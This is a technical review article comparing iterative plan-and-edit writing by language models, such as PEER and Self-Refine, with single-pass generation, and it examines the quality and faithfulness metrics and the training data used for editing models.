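# Repeated plan-and-edit writing by language models compared with single-pass generation: quality and faithfulness

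## One-pass writing, revision, and what faithfulness means

A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word. To write, the model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. In single-pass generation, which some researchers call one-shot generation, the user receives the text as soon as the model finishes it. In repeated plan-and-edit writing, that first text is a draft. A person or a program states what should change, the model makes the change, and the cycle repeats. People mostly write this way, and researchers have built systems that imitate them. Researchers disagree about whether these systems produce better text and whether that text stays closer to its source documents.

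### What a single pass can and cannot do

Suppose a model must write a text x, made of the tokens x₁ to xₙ, from a set of documents D. The probability it gives to the whole text is a product with one factor per token:

P(x | D) = P(x₁ | D) × P(x₂ | D, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | D, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor depends on the documents and on the tokens to the left, so the model picks the fifth word before the sixth exists. Every later factor then depends on the fifth word, and no step of the procedure replaces it. A model that has written "The cause of the damage was" has to finish the sentence somehow, even if the documents never mention a cause. It can add a correction later, but it cannot delete what it has written.

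There is some evidence that this matters for accuracy. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had people check short biographies by three commercial systems of the time, claim by claim, and found markedly more unsupported claims in the later parts of each text. They suggest that this happens because facts that come early in a biography, such as nationality and profession, are more common in the training data, and because early errors carry forward into later text. Only the second cause comes from writing in one pass, and their data do not separate the two.

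Newer "reasoning" models write out long working before the final answer and may draft and criticise within it. The product formula still applies to the working and the answer together, but the final answer can now build on an earlier attempt. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason to retest older conclusions about revision.

### The revision loop

*PEER* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2022) formally defines the loop for a model trained to edit. Round t starts from the current text xₜ and a set of background documents Dₜ. The model or a person writes a plan pₜ, a short phrase such as "add more information" or "fix grammar errors". The model then writes a new version, xₜ₊₁, that carries out the plan. It may then add an explanation of the edit, which can have the same wording as the plan. The loop stops when a round leaves the text unchanged (xₙ = xₙ₋₁) or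 when it meets a halting rule chosen in advance, such as a limit of three rounds. It can also start from an empty text, in which case the first round writes the first draft.

Within one round, the model writes the plan and then the new text as a single sequence z:

P(pₜ, xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, Dₜ) = P(z₁ | xₜ, Dₜ) × P(z₂ | xₜ, Dₜ, z₁) × … × P(zₙ | xₜ, Dₜ, z₁, …, zₙ₋₁)

A plan-and-edit step generates text from left to right, as single-pass generation does. Schick and colleagues' model rewrites a whole paragraph even to change one word. Unlike in single-pass generation, the model's input contains the complete previous version, including the words after the part being changed, and every token of the new text depends on a plan that came first. Any advantage of repeated planning and editing has to come from those inputs or from the extra computation.

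An earlier definition of the task shows why the model needs both the plan and the documents. In *Text Editing by Command*, Faltings, Galley and colleagues (2020) defined the task as producing an edited document from the original, a user's command, and "grounding", meaning snippets of outside text supplied by a search engine. They argue that the model needs the command to know what kind of edit to make and the grounding for the knowledge to make it. Their model changed one sentence at a time because they saw a larger revision as a series of small ones.

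The loop does not require special training. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) ran it with one general model and three prompts, one each for the draft, feedback on the draft, and the rewrite. The feedback serves as the plan, so they prompted for feedback that names a concrete action and the phrase that needs it. Each rewrite prompt contains all the earlier drafts and feedback so that the model can avoid repeating mistakes. The loop ends after a set number of rounds, at most four in their experiments, or when the feedback contains a signal to stop.

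*Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) points out that three rounds of revision take seven model calls, one for the draft and two for each round. Comparing the result with a single call therefore mixes the effect of criticism with the effect of making seven times as many calls. A baseline that gives a simpler method the same number of calls, for instance seven independent attempts, removes the second effect.

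### Two kinds of plan, two kinds of feedback

Researchers use "planning" for two different things. An edit plan states how an existing text should change, and a content plan is an outline, made before or during writing, of what the text will say. For a news item about a library closure, "remove unsourced claim" is an edit plan and "date, reason, cost, where to borrow books" is a content plan. A model can follow a content plan and still write in a single pass, so evidence that outlines help is not evidence that revision helps. Schick and colleagues list earlier systems for summaries and stories that had a separate content-planning stage.

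Lee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of refinement by the feedback the model receives between rounds. In self-refinement it receives none, so it has to find the faults itself and decide when to stop. In guided refinement it receives outside criticism, which in their benchmark is a list of the requirements that its last answer failed. They also test a middle setting, in which the model gets feedback on some of the requirements and has to infer the rest. In other work, the guidance may come from a person, a second model, a checking program or retrieved evidence.

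Usage of "self" varies. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) uses it for loops that may include outside critics and verifiers, as long as they run without continuous human supervision. The narrower sense, which excludes outside critics and verifiers, is more useful for comparing methods of revision because it isolates whether a model can find its own errors.

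### Faithful, true and good

A text is faithful if the source documents support everything in it, and factual if what it states is true of the world. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) distinguish fact-checking, which compares a claim with all available knowledge, from consistency checking, which compares it with one document that may be wrong. Quality here mainly means coherence, fluency and relevance, which is the balance of important to superfluous information. In *QuestEval*, Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021) tested their measure on a large set of human ratings that scored summaries on these three criteria and, separately, on consistency with the source.

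Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, give an example of a summary with a true detail that its source did not support. A BBC article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won his party's nomination for mayor of London. It did not mention the year of the election, but one model's summary correctly gave it as 2016. They call any content that the document does not support a hallucination. A hallucination is intrinsic if the model garbled material from the document, and extrinsic if it added something new. They consider a true addition acceptable when it improves the summary, though they note that the field has not agreed on this. The question rarely arose with the summarisers of 2020, since over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations the researchers found were false.

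A small invented example shows all three properties. Take this notice as the source:

> The Harlow Street library closed on 3 March for roof repairs. The council expects the work to take ten weeks. The repairs will cost £240,000. Readers can borrow books from the Mill Road branch until the library reopens.

A model drafts a summary:

> The Harlow Street library closed on 3 March for roof repairs after a storm. The work will cost £240,000 and should take ten weeks.

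The draft makes five claims: the date, the repairs, the storm, the cost and the duration. The notice supports four of them, a share of 4/5, or 80%. The edit plan is "remove unsourced claim", and the edit gives:

> The Harlow Street library closed on 3 March for roof repairs. The work will cost £240,000 and should take ten weeks.

The share is now 4/4, or 100%. A second plan, "add where readers can borrow books", would bring in the Mill Road branch. The table compares these versions with a hypothetical over-edited one that keeps only the closing date.

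| Version | Claims | Claims with support | Share | Source's five facts covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 5 | 4 | 80% | 4 |
| After "remove unsourced claim" | 4 | 4 | 100% | 4 |
| After "add where readers can borrow books" | 5 | 5 | 100% | 5 |
| Closing date only | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 |

If a storm did damage the roof, the draft was factual but not faithful, and the first edit deleted a true statement. If the notice contains a misprint and the repairs will cost £420,000, the edited version is faithful but false. The version with only the closing date may be faithful and true, but it leaves out what someone who wants a book needs to know.

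### How researchers measure all this

The oldest measures compare a text with one that a person wrote. *ROUGE* (2004) is a set of scores that count the words, word sequences and word pairs a summary shares with human summaries. Good paraphrase lowers the scores, and a wrong name barely affects them. In the Goldsmith case, a summary that named "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" as the new mayor scored 45.7 out of 100 for single-word overlap, against 66.7 for an accurate one.

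Overlap is an even worse guide for edits, because the old and new versions are nearly the same text. Faltings and colleagues found that copying the input scored 0.67 on BLEU, another overlap measure, while their trained editor scored 0.70. Two alternatives measure the change itself. SARI averages how well the words that a system added, deleted and kept match those in a reference edit. It still penalizes valid edits that differ from the reference, and unchanged text can score well above zero. Schick and colleagues report 32.7 out of 100 for leaving Wikipedia text untouched. Exact match is the share of edits that reproduce the reference word for word, so it gives no credit for good edits worded differently. Faltings and colleagues suspect that most of the 30% their model got exactly right were minor fluency fixes.

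QuestEval needs no reference summary. To measure precision, one model writes questions from the summary and another checks whether the source gives the same answers. To measure recall, the method tests whether the summary answers questions written from the source, with more weight on the important ones. The final score is the harmonic mean, 2PR/(P+R). In the library example, "What happened before the repairs?" would expose the storm and "Where can readers borrow books?" would expose the omission. However, the recall score credits a summary for answering a question even if the answer is wrong. Scialom and colleagues also report only a moderate correlation with human ratings of consistency, 0.42, compared with 0.11 for ROUGE with one reference summary.

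Trained consistency checkers classify whether a source supports a text. Kryściński and colleagues trained one, FactCC, on about a million examples made by rules that swapped names, numbers and pronouns in source sentences or negated the sentences. It reached 74% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, and it mostly failed by missing commonsense errors. It also does not handle errors between summary sentences, such as events in the wrong order. DAE, from Goyal and Durrett's *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (2020), classifies each grammatical relation in a sentence separately, so it can locate the faulty phrase, but it does not detect omissions.

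Claim-by-claim checking is the method of the worked example. Min and colleagues split a text into statements that each carry one piece of information and compute

share = (number of claims the source supports) / (number of claims in the text).

*FActScore* measures faithfulness when the source is the given documents. With a broad reference such as Wikipedia, which the paper used, it comes closer to measuring factuality. The method assumes that support is never a matter of opinion, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a more recent open-source version, keeps all three assumptions. The score also does not account for omissions, so deleting doubtful sentences is an easy way to raise it, which matters a great deal for any study of editing.

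LLM judges are language models that score texts or choose between them. Lee and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4.1 answer about ten yes-or-no checklist questions per problem. A judge can miss the same errors as the model it grades. Madaan and colleagues reported a correlation of 68% to 82% between GPT-4's preferences and human ones, depending on the task, and GPT-4 was also one of the models they tested.

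Human preference, usually a blind choice between two texts, is the most direct measure of quality. It is a poor measure of faithfulness unless the readers also study the source, because they can't tell from the library draft alone that the storm is unsupported. Even readers who check the source disagree. Kryściński and colleagues tried to collect consistency labels from crowd workers, found too little agreement to rely on, and labelled the test set themselves. Min and colleagues paid freelancers to judge one claim at a time, and the freelancers agreed in 88% to 96% of cases.

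### Four views of revision

Some researchers think a model should learn to plan and edit from records of how people revise. Others think a capable general model can improve its own text when prompted, without such training. A third view is that revision helps reliably only when it brings in information from outside the writing model. Still others argue that much of the apparent gain comes from extra computation, and that single-pass writing does as well when given the same amount of computation.

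## The case for models trained to plan and edit

Most of the text that language models learn from, such as web pages and books, shows only the final version. Training on it gives models practice at producing finished sentences, but little direct practice at editing, such as finding a wrong date in a paragraph and correcting it without changing anything else. Some researchers want models to learn these steps too, from records of people editing.

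The case for these models is partly about the user and partly about the text. In *Text Editing by Command*, Faltings and colleagues observed that writers often redraft to work out what they want to say. Their requirements change as the draft takes shape, so even an error-free system would have to let them revise. Schick and colleagues argued that many small updates break the task of writing consistent, factual text into easier ones. These claims need different evidence, because a person may like working with an editing model even if its finished text is no better than text written in one pass.

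### The forerunners

Faltings and colleagues trained T5, an open text-to-text model from Google, on about a million single-sentence changes to Wikipedia articles. The comment that an editor left with each change served as the command. The full model, which received the old sentence, the command and search-engine snippets, reproduced the editor's new sentence exactly in 30% of test cases. The figure fell to 20% without the command, 18% without the snippets, and 17% with only the old sentence. Removing either the command or the snippets lowered the figure nearly as much as removing both, which supports the researchers' argument that a model needs both. The full model did much better on changes to wording (36% exact) than on changes to content (10%).

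Crowd workers then compared the model's edits with those of the Wikipedia editors on 200 examples. Asked which edit better carried out the command, they favoured the human's in 41% of judgements and the model's in 27%. Asked which edit stayed closer to the snippets, they favoured the model's in 36% and the human's in 29%. The Wikipedia editors had not worked from those snippets, which may account for some of the model's lead on the second question.

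The model learned from single edits, but the researchers also tried it on a series of them. They started from a false sentence, "Geoff Hinton is an English tennis player", and gave the commands "fix profession", "add nationality", "add birthdate" and "add most famous work". The result was a correct two-sentence entry on the computer scientist. A person chose among the model's top three outputs after each command, and the researchers did not count the example as an empirical result. They warned that a model that does well on one edit might not do well on several, since each edit depends on the earlier ones.

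Reid and Neubig (2022), in *Learning to Model Editing Processes*, made that path the thing to be learned. Where a one-pass model gives a probability to the final text, theirs gives one to the whole series of versions:

P(x₁, …, x_N | x₀) = P(x₁ | x₀) × P(x₂ | x₀, x₁) × … × P(x_N | x₀, …, x_N₋₁)

Each x here is a complete version of the document, and x₀ is usually empty. In principle, the probability of a finished text is the sum of the probabilities of every history that ends in it. In practice there are too many histories to enumerate, and Reid and Neubig did not attempt to compute this sum. Their model, EditPro, conditions on at most the last three versions. It first marks each token of the current version as keep, delete, replace or insert, and then writes new words where they are needed.

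The model predicted editors' next changes better when it was also given earlier versions of the text. On Wikipedia, its perplexity was 57.3 with only the current version, 53.9 with one earlier version and 50.8 with two. Lower perplexity means the model assigned higher probability to the real edits. Crowd workers rated how natural sampled edits looked on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average rose from 2.5 to 3.2 when the model had one earlier version.

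The samples were poor. Starting from a sentence about the location of Europe, the model without history went on to produce insults about France. The model with one earlier version replaced the sentence with a string of random letters and, one step later, restored part of the original without removing the letters. Wikipedia's edit history contains a lot of vandalism and repairs, and the model had learned to imitate both. Reid and Neubig did not compare finished texts with texts written in one pass.

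### How PEER writes

Like Faltings and colleagues, Schick and colleagues combined commands with outside documents. Their model, PEER ("plan, edit, explain, repeat"), can also take a text from an empty page to a finished version. They trained a three-billion-parameter version of T5 on about five million Wikipedia edits, using the editors' comments as plans, and added machine-generated examples.

In each round, the model receives the title, the current text and up to three reference documents, each a passage of about 100 words from a web page with the page's title and domain. The input can hold up to 1,024 tokens and the output 384, so the model works on a paragraph or two at a time.

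The published version of Schick and colleagues' paper illustrates a round with a paragraph on a Nigerian brewery, Golden Guinea Breweries, that gives 1970 as the year of its establishment:

1. **Plan.** The plan is "Fix incorrect information". When a person supplies it, the model simply continues from there.
2. **Edit.** One of the reference passages, from a financial website, says that the brewery was founded in 1962. The model writes out the paragraph again with that year in it and a citation to the passage.
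3. **Explain.** A separately trained model describes the change: "Corrected founding date".
4. **Repeat.** The new paragraph becomes the input to the next round.

Schick and colleagues tested the model's explanations and citations separately. Three of the researchers compared its explanations of 50 Wikipedia edits with the editors' original comments, without knowing which was which, and preferred the model's in 59% of cases and the editors' in 28%. On 2,351 edits in which a Wikipedia editor had only added a citation, the model cited the right document in the right place 74% of the time. It could almost never add a supporting quotation without help.

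The best evidence for this kind of training comes from six short editing tasks, such as correcting grammar, simplifying a sentence and updating an article from new documents. A PEER model with three billion parameters, trained with machine-written plans, averaged a SARI score of 43.6, compared with 39.4 for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter instruction-following model of the time. Copying the input unchanged scored 28.9.

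Most of the four-point gap comes from one task, the removal of biased wording, on which PEER scored 56.6 and InstructGPT 33.9. The instruction every model received for it was "Remove POV". "POV" is Wikipedia editors' shorthand for a slanted point of view, so a model trained on their comments would know the phrase well. Without that task, PEER averages 41.0 and InstructGPT 40.5, and InstructGPT is ahead on three of the remaining five tasks. PEER still did about as well on average at about a sixtieth of the size, and it was clearly better on the two tasks that required using documents.

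### The comparison with WikiLM

These tasks all start from an existing text. To compare repeated editing with one-pass writing, Schick and colleagues collected the introductions of 500 Wikipedia articles, each with three reference documents. They used 100 to tune output length and 400 for the test.

PEER's baseline, WikiLM, started from the same T5 model and trained on the same data with the same settings, but it learned to write whole passages rather than edit existing ones. For each edit in the data, it learned to produce the edited version from the title, the documents and a marker showing whether the passage was an introduction, without the version before the edit.

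PEER wrote in three modes. In the autonomous mode, it made all its own plans. In the manual mode, it followed the same three plans for every article: "Create page", then "Add more information" twice. In the collaborative mode, it followed those three plans and added one of its own after each of the first two, for a total of five rounds.

WikiLM tended to write short introductions, which lowers ROUGE, a measure of overlap with the real introduction. The researchers therefore tuned each system's length penalty, a decoder setting that affects output length, to get the best ROUGE-1 on the 100 tuning examples. They also stopped every system from repeating any five-token sequence. QuestEval compared the outputs only with the three reference documents. The real introductions often contain facts missing from those documents, so a faithful system could not be expected to match them.

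| Measure | WikiLM, one pass | PEER, autonomous | PEER, manual | PEER, collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | 38.7 | 40.6 | 41.1 | 41.0 |
| ROUGE-1 (words) | 38.4 | 37.7 | 39.4 | 39.5 |
| ROUGE-2 (word pairs) | 16.9 | 15.8 | 17.0 | 17.2 |
| ROUGE-L (longest shared sequence) | 27.3 | 26.2 | 28.1 | 28.4 |
| Length penalty | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Working alone, PEER scored lower than WikiLM, which writes in one pass, on all three measures of overlap with the real introductions. When a person gave it three generic plans, PEER scored higher than WikiLM by a point or less. Adding its own plans to the person's made almost no difference. On QuestEval, every version of PEER beat WikiLM by 1.9 to 2.4 points.

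Schick and colleagues suspect that autonomous PEER trails WikiLM on ROUGE because WikiLM had more practice generating text. When an editor replaced one word in a paragraph, PEER learned to replace that word, while WikiLM learned to write the whole paragraph. This does not explain why the generic plans helped as much as they did. A model making its own plans may imitate Wikipedia editors, who mostly tidy. An automatic classifier labelled 57% of the edits in Faltings and colleagues' earlier data as changes to grammar, style or formatting and 25% as changes to content. A person who asks twice for more information would steer the model away from tidying, but Schick and colleagues did not test this explanation.

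### Whether repetition made the text more faithful

In the first version of the paper, from 2022, Schick and colleagues described the QuestEval scores as "demonstrating" that repeated updating helps the model stay faithful to its documents. They changed this to "suggesting" in the version published at ICLR in 2023. The new wording still overstates the evidence, because PEER differs from WikiLM in its training as well as in the number of rounds, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

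Schick and colleagues plot results by round only for ROUGE-1. It would have helped to also report QuestEval after PEER's first round, with the plan "Create page", because at that point PEER is a single-pass writer trained as an editor. A score already near 41 would mean that the gain came from the training, while a score that started near WikiLM's 38.7 and rose with each round would mean that it came from the repetition.

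There is some reason to suspect that training affects how closely these models stick to their documents. In training, WikiLM had to produce entire passages from three excerpts of about 100 words each. Where a passage cited fewer than three usable sources, the researchers filled the gap with web pages retrieved for the spot where the old and new versions differ. These excerpts will often support the change but contain little about the rest of the passage, so the training pushed WikiLM to state things its documents did not contain. PEER could copy the rest from the previous version and needed the documents only for what was new. A model trained like PEER might stick more closely to its documents even in a first draft. This is an inference from the set-up, and nobody has tested it on these models.

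QuestEval is also an imperfect measure of faithfulness, because it rewards a text for covering the source as well as for being supported by it. Two of the three plans in manual mode were "Add more information", which should raise coverage whether or not the text becomes more accurate. None of the plans asked the model to check anything. The paper gives only the combined score, so the two-point lead could reflect better coverage, fewer unsupported claims or both. QuestEval scores also correlate only moderately with human ratings of consistency. With 400 texts, no margin of error and no human ratings of the introductions, the lead is weak evidence.

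The researchers also report that, despite its QuestEval scores, PEER still made false or unsupported statements "in many cases". They add that its citations could make matters worse, since a claim with a citation looks more trustworthy and a reader may not check it.

For the published version, Schick and colleagues also examined 100 edits by a larger PEER model with 11 billion parameters. They chose only edits that differed from the Wikipedia editor's, so the sample overstates how often PEER goes wrong. Half of the edits had no error, and 34 had faults such as repeated phrases, changes unrelated to the plan or plans too vague to follow. The other 16 contained invented material, and in ten of those the plan forced the model to invent by calling for a new fact, such as a date of birth, that none of the documents contained. This is a risk of using plans, whereas WikiLM could also invent things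 but had no instruction that required it to.

The paper's best-known example shows one plan causing an error and another fixing it. The researchers had the 11-billion-parameter model write a short encyclopaedia entry about PEER itself, using the paper's author list, its abstract and a figure caption as documents. After several ordinary plans, the person typed "Add info on the scandal", although there was no scandal. The model wrote that PEER was known for its alleged use by the Chinese government to censor the internet. In the next round the person gave no plan, so the model wrote its own, "remove unsourced claim", and deleted the sentence.

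Schick and colleagues present this deletion as something that ordinary left-to-right models cannot do. It shows what an editing model can do, but it is weak evidence of what the model usually does. In each round the model produced three candidates and a person picked one, so the deletion may have been one option among others. The false claim also came from a plan that WikiLM would never have received. The case for faithfulness depends on how often PEER, working alone, deletes unsupported claims or leaves them in place, which the researchers do not report. When they ran PEER three times over the same text in their editing tasks, some scores rose and others fell.

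"PEER: A Collaborative Language Model" acknowledges some limits. The system that found the reference documents had access to the finished text, which a real writer would not have. Faltings and colleagues took the same shortcut by building search queries with keywords from the target sentence. In the WikiLM comparison both systems received documents, so this does not necessarily favour PEER, but both probably scored higher than they would with documents from an ordinary search. Because PEER rewrites whole paragraphs, it cannot handle an entire article. All the tests were in English.

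### Later tests

No later study appears to have repeated the WikiLM comparison with a stronger model. Several studies have tested parts of the idea, with mixed results.

The cleanest experiment isolates the effect of taking turns. In *Interactive Text Generation*, Faltings, Galley and colleagues (2023) trained a model to write a sentence with the help of a simulated user who knows the target sentence and corrects single words. The model received six corrections, either all at the start or two in each of three rounds, with a chance to redraft between rounds. The three-round version scored about 7 points higher on BLEU and 4 to 5 points higher on two other automatic measures.

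Because the number of corrections was the same, Faltings and colleagues credit the gain to interactivity alone. Part of it probably comes from better-aimed help, since a user who has seen a draft can skip the words the model got right and use corrections on the others. The gain depends on a user who knows the answer, which PEER lacks in autonomous mode, and the test covered only single sentences from news summaries.

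Some later work is about style. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) describes a pipeline that takes a first draft from any model, lists the spans that could be better phrased, writes a replacement for each and swaps them in. The list of spans serves as an edit plan. The researchers trained a model to do the editing and collected preferences from professional writers to validate the pipeline. The edits target phrasing, so they aim to improve quality, not faithfulness.

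*ScholaWrite* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained models directly on records of people writing. It recorded the keystrokes of graduate students writing five computer science papers over four months, and labelled about 62,000 edits with the writer's intention, such as generating ideas, producing text or improving clarity. When models fine-tuned on these records wrote in repeated steps, they switched between planning, drafting and revising more as people do. Le and colleagues report that gaps in the quality of the text remained, so a model can learn to imitate how people work without writing better text. The records also contain little that would teach accuracy, since 57% of the edits produced new text and only 0.7% corrected evidence such as numbers or equations.

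*Reviser* (Diab, 2026) is the closest recent comparison of single-pass writing with a model trained to edit. Diab trained models to write through cursor actions (insert a token, move, delete or stop), so they can change earlier text as they write. The comparison models had the same size, 100 million or 300 million parameters, and wrote from left to right. Each model continued 3,000 web texts from a short opening, and language models judged the results after Diab had cut each pair to the same length. Two strong judges, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, preferred the left-to-right models, with the cursor models winning only 16% to 31% of comparisons. A third, smaller judge rated the two about even.

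In further tests, the more a model had learned to move its cursor around the text, the worse it wrote. Models trained on writing orders fitted to real writers' keystrokes did about as well as left-to-right models, but those orders move the cursor only one to three times per hundred tokens. Learning a more human order therefore brought no clear gain in continuing a text.

Diab also trained some models to type a wrong token and delete it at once, and planted errors to see which ones they would delete. The models deleted accidental repetitions about 86% of the time but plausible wrong words 5% of the time, hardly more often than correct words. This matters for faithfulness because invented details in summaries tend to be plausible, like the storm in the library notice.

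The cursor model did better when the task was to edit an existing draft. Diab compared it with a model that received the same draft and instruction but rewrote the whole text. On a mixed set of editing tasks, the cursor model scored 7.2 SARI points higher at the smaller size and 4.5 higher at the larger, in a third of the steps. However, copying the input unchanged would have scored 57.9, and much of the cursor model's lead came from items where the rewriting model changed text it should have left alone. The rewriting model was better at correcting grammar. Diab's models are tiny by current standards and worked without plans or source documents, so the study does not test the QuestEval result for PEER.

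## The training data an editing model needs

Diab's cursor models deleted accidental repetitions but missed plausible wrong words, probably because of how Diab trained them. Diab inserted a wrong token before about one in twenty tokens of ordinary web text, and the models had to delete it. Each wrong token came from the same passage, at most four positions away, so the errors mostly looked like stutters. The models therefore got almost no practice at removing well-phrased false details.

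Finished web text gives a model even less practice at editing, because a published page leaves out the earlier versions and the reasons for changing them. A developer could save the same pages at different dates and compare them, but Schick and colleagues point out that these pairs of versions would usually still lack plans, sources and explanations.

### What one training example contains

A full example has four parts. For the summary of the Harlow Street library notice, they would be:

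| Part | Content | Role in training |
|---|---|---|
| Old text | The summary that blames a storm | Input |
| Supporting documents | The library notice, which mentions no storm | Input |
| Plan | "Remove unsourced claim" | Output (or input, if a person supplies it) |
| New text | The summary without the storm | Output |

Without the old text, the model only learns to write from documents in one pass, as WikiLM did. Without the notice, nothing in the example shows that the remark about the storm lacks support, so the model can only learn that people tend to delete remarks like it. Without the plan, removing that remark and adding the Mill Road branch are both reasonable next edits, and nothing in the input indicates which one the editor chose.

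Much of the text a model learns to output from such examples is copied from the input. On the same set of edits, Diab's rewriting model had to predict 531 million tokens, while the cursor model, which outputs only the changes, had to predict 247 million.

### Five million edits from Wikipedia

Schick and colleagues chose Wikipedia for PEER because it comes close to supplying all four parts. It keeps every version of every article, editors usually leave a comment when they save a change, and many paragraphs cite web pages. The researchers took the February 2022 copy of the English edition and used each comment as a stand-in for the plan and also for the explanation. They then discarded a good deal:

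- edits that someone later reverted, and edits that bots made on their own;
- edits that touched more than two paragraphs, or whose paragraphs ran to more than 384 tokens before or after the change;
- versions of more than 50,000 characters, because the time needed to compare two versions grows with the square of their length;
- edits with words such as "template" or "infobox" in the comment, which usually mark automatic changes or changes to parts of the page that the researchers strip out anyway;
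- edits that cite documents they could not retrieve, and all edits to pages that appear in their tests.

They also removed some of the edits with frequently repeated comments, so that stock phrases would not dominate the plans. They trained the model for 20,000 steps of 256 examples each, or about five million edits.

Dropping reverted edits removes much of the vandalism that Reid and Neubig's model had learned to imitate. However, limiting the data to changes in one or two paragraphs leaves out examples of people reorganising an article. Other collections have the same gap. *Making Revisions Understandable* (2026), a survey of public revision data, lists sets ranging from about 3,000 sentence pairs from student essays to 786,000 pairs from Wikipedia sections. It warns that sentence-level analysis can hide broader patterns such as reordering.

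The researchers took the supporting documents from the pages that the edited paragraphs cite, and searched a large web collection to fill gaps. A ranking model chose the 100 words from each cited page that best fit the new text.

### Making the missing pieces

Even after this filtering, many comments were vague or missing, and many edits had no usable source. Wikipedia also contains only one kind of writing, and most other sites publish only finished text. To fill these gaps, Schick and colleagues trained three more models on the same edits, rearranging the parts so that each model learned to supply one missing piece.

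| Model | Receives | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| PEER-Undo | New text, documents | A plan and the old text |
| PEER-Explain | Old text, new text, documents | A comment on the change |
| PEER-Document | Old text, new text, plan | A source that would support the change |

PEER-Undo makes backward edits. Given a finished text, it guesses what the text looked like one edit earlier. Run repeatedly, it takes a text back to an empty page, and the chain read in the other direction is a synthetic edit history. The researchers demonstrate this on a sentence from their own paper, which says that, like two earlier groups, they turned to Wikipedia as a single source that meets nearly all their needs. PEER-Undo took it apart in seven steps, and PEER-Explain wrote a plan for redoing each one:

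| Step | What PEER-Undo did | Plan for the forward edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Removed the citation of Reid and Neubig | "add Reid and Neubig" |
| 2 | Changed "comes" to "come" | "fix grammatical error" |
| 3 | Removed the remaining citation | "Add reference to prior work on text editing" |
| 4 | Cut everything after "Wikipedia" | "add a bit more to the last sentence" |
| 5 | Cut the opening remark about earlier work | "add prior work" |
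| 6 | Cut "in overcoming this issue" | "add 'in overcoming this issue'" |
| 7 | Deleted what was left, "Our first step is turning to Wikipedia" | "add a sentence" |

The steps are sensible, even though the model had never trained on scientific papers. But six of the seven forward edits add something and the seventh fixes grammar, so none removes a false or unsupported statement. This is partly by design. To keep the chain from looping forever, the researchers specify how many words longer or shorter the earlier version should be. For their training data, they drew that number from a normal distribution with a mean of ten words shorter and a standard deviation of eight, so the earlier version is longer only about one time in ten. Backward edits made this way give a model many examples of expanding a text and few of cutting one. Whatever ability PEER has to remove unsourced claims must therefore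 come mostly from real Wikipedia edits.

Schick and colleagues applied PEER-Undo only once to each text, which they found sufficient. They found that the plans it wrote did not match the edits, so they had PEER-Explain write new ones.

Choosing a plan takes some care. PEER-Explain proposes several candidates e₁ to eₖ for an edit, and the researchers keep the one that makes the real edit most likely under the main model:

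chosen plan = the eⱼ with the highest P(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, Dₜ, eⱼ)

On its own, this rule favours plans that reveal the text of the edit. In one example, the edit added a citation and a little detail to a sentence about a grammar data set. The main model gave the words of the new text an average probability of 0.16 under the plan "add citation" and 0.26 under a plan that named the cited authors and the year. A model trained on plans like the second would learn to copy its instructions. The researchers therefore required 80% of the synthetic plans to share no words with the edit. They also had 80% begin with a verb, since people tend to phrase requests that way.

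PEER-Document similarly writes several candidate sources and adds the one that most helps the main model reproduce the edit to the training data. The researchers used these invented sources only in training. The sources mattered most for quotations, because most Wikipedia edits that add a quotation take it from an offline source or a page that no longer exists. PEER almost never added a quotation on request before it was trained on 8,739 extra examples. Afterwards, it scored 13.6 out of 100 for overlap with the quotations editors had chosen. It scored 58.1 when the researchers told it where to quote and forced it to copy from the source, compared with 50.6 for quoting the opening words of the document.

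### What each piece contributed

To measure how much plans and documents help, the researchers trained versions of PEER without plans, documents or both, then tested them on 4,000 Wikipedia edits that none of the models had seen.

| PEER receives | Exact match (%) | SARI |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and documents | 23.1 | 55.5 |
| Documents only | 18.0 | 52.0 |
| Plan only | 19.8 | 51.7 |
| Neither | 13.5 | 45.9 |
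| (Input copied unchanged) | 0.4 | 32.7 |

Removing the plan lowers PEER's exact match by 5.1 points, removing the documents lowers it by 3.3, and removing both lowers it by 9.6, which is close to the sum of the separate losses. Schick and colleagues call this in line with the earlier result of Faltings and colleagues, but the pattern is different. In the earlier experiment, the plan or the documents alone gave almost no benefit, which suggested that a model needs both at once, whereas PEER gets a good part of the benefit from either.

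Both pieces probably look more valuable in this test than they would be to a user. The plan is the editor's own comment on the change the model has to reproduce, so it contains information about the answer.

The researchers tested backward edits on subjects for which the model had no edit histories. They collected finished news articles from Wikinews and finished questions from seven forums on the question-and-answer site StackExchange, ran PEER-Undo on them, and trained PEER for another 1,000 steps on a mixture of the resulting synthetic edits and the original data. They tested PEER on real edits from the same sites. The scores below include partial credit when the model reproduced only part of the editor's change.

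| Subject | Finished texts | Score without backward edits | Score with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 125,664 | 21.3 | 23.3 |
| Cooking | 22,517 | 11.0 | 13.2 |
| Gardening | 13,258 | 4.4 | 8.1 |
| Law | 16,418 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Films | 19,601 | 6.7 | 9.9 |
| Politics | 10,676 | 6.8 | 11.6 |
| Travel | 38,961 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| Workplace | 18,231 | 6.9 | 8.3 |

Scores rose in every subject, by 1.4 to 4.8 points. The paper also gives the gains as percentages, such as 84% for gardening, which sound larger because the starting scores were low. The experiment does not show how much of the gain comes from practice at editing. Training also exposed the adapted models to thousands of texts in the right style, and a model trained on those texts without any editing might have improved too.

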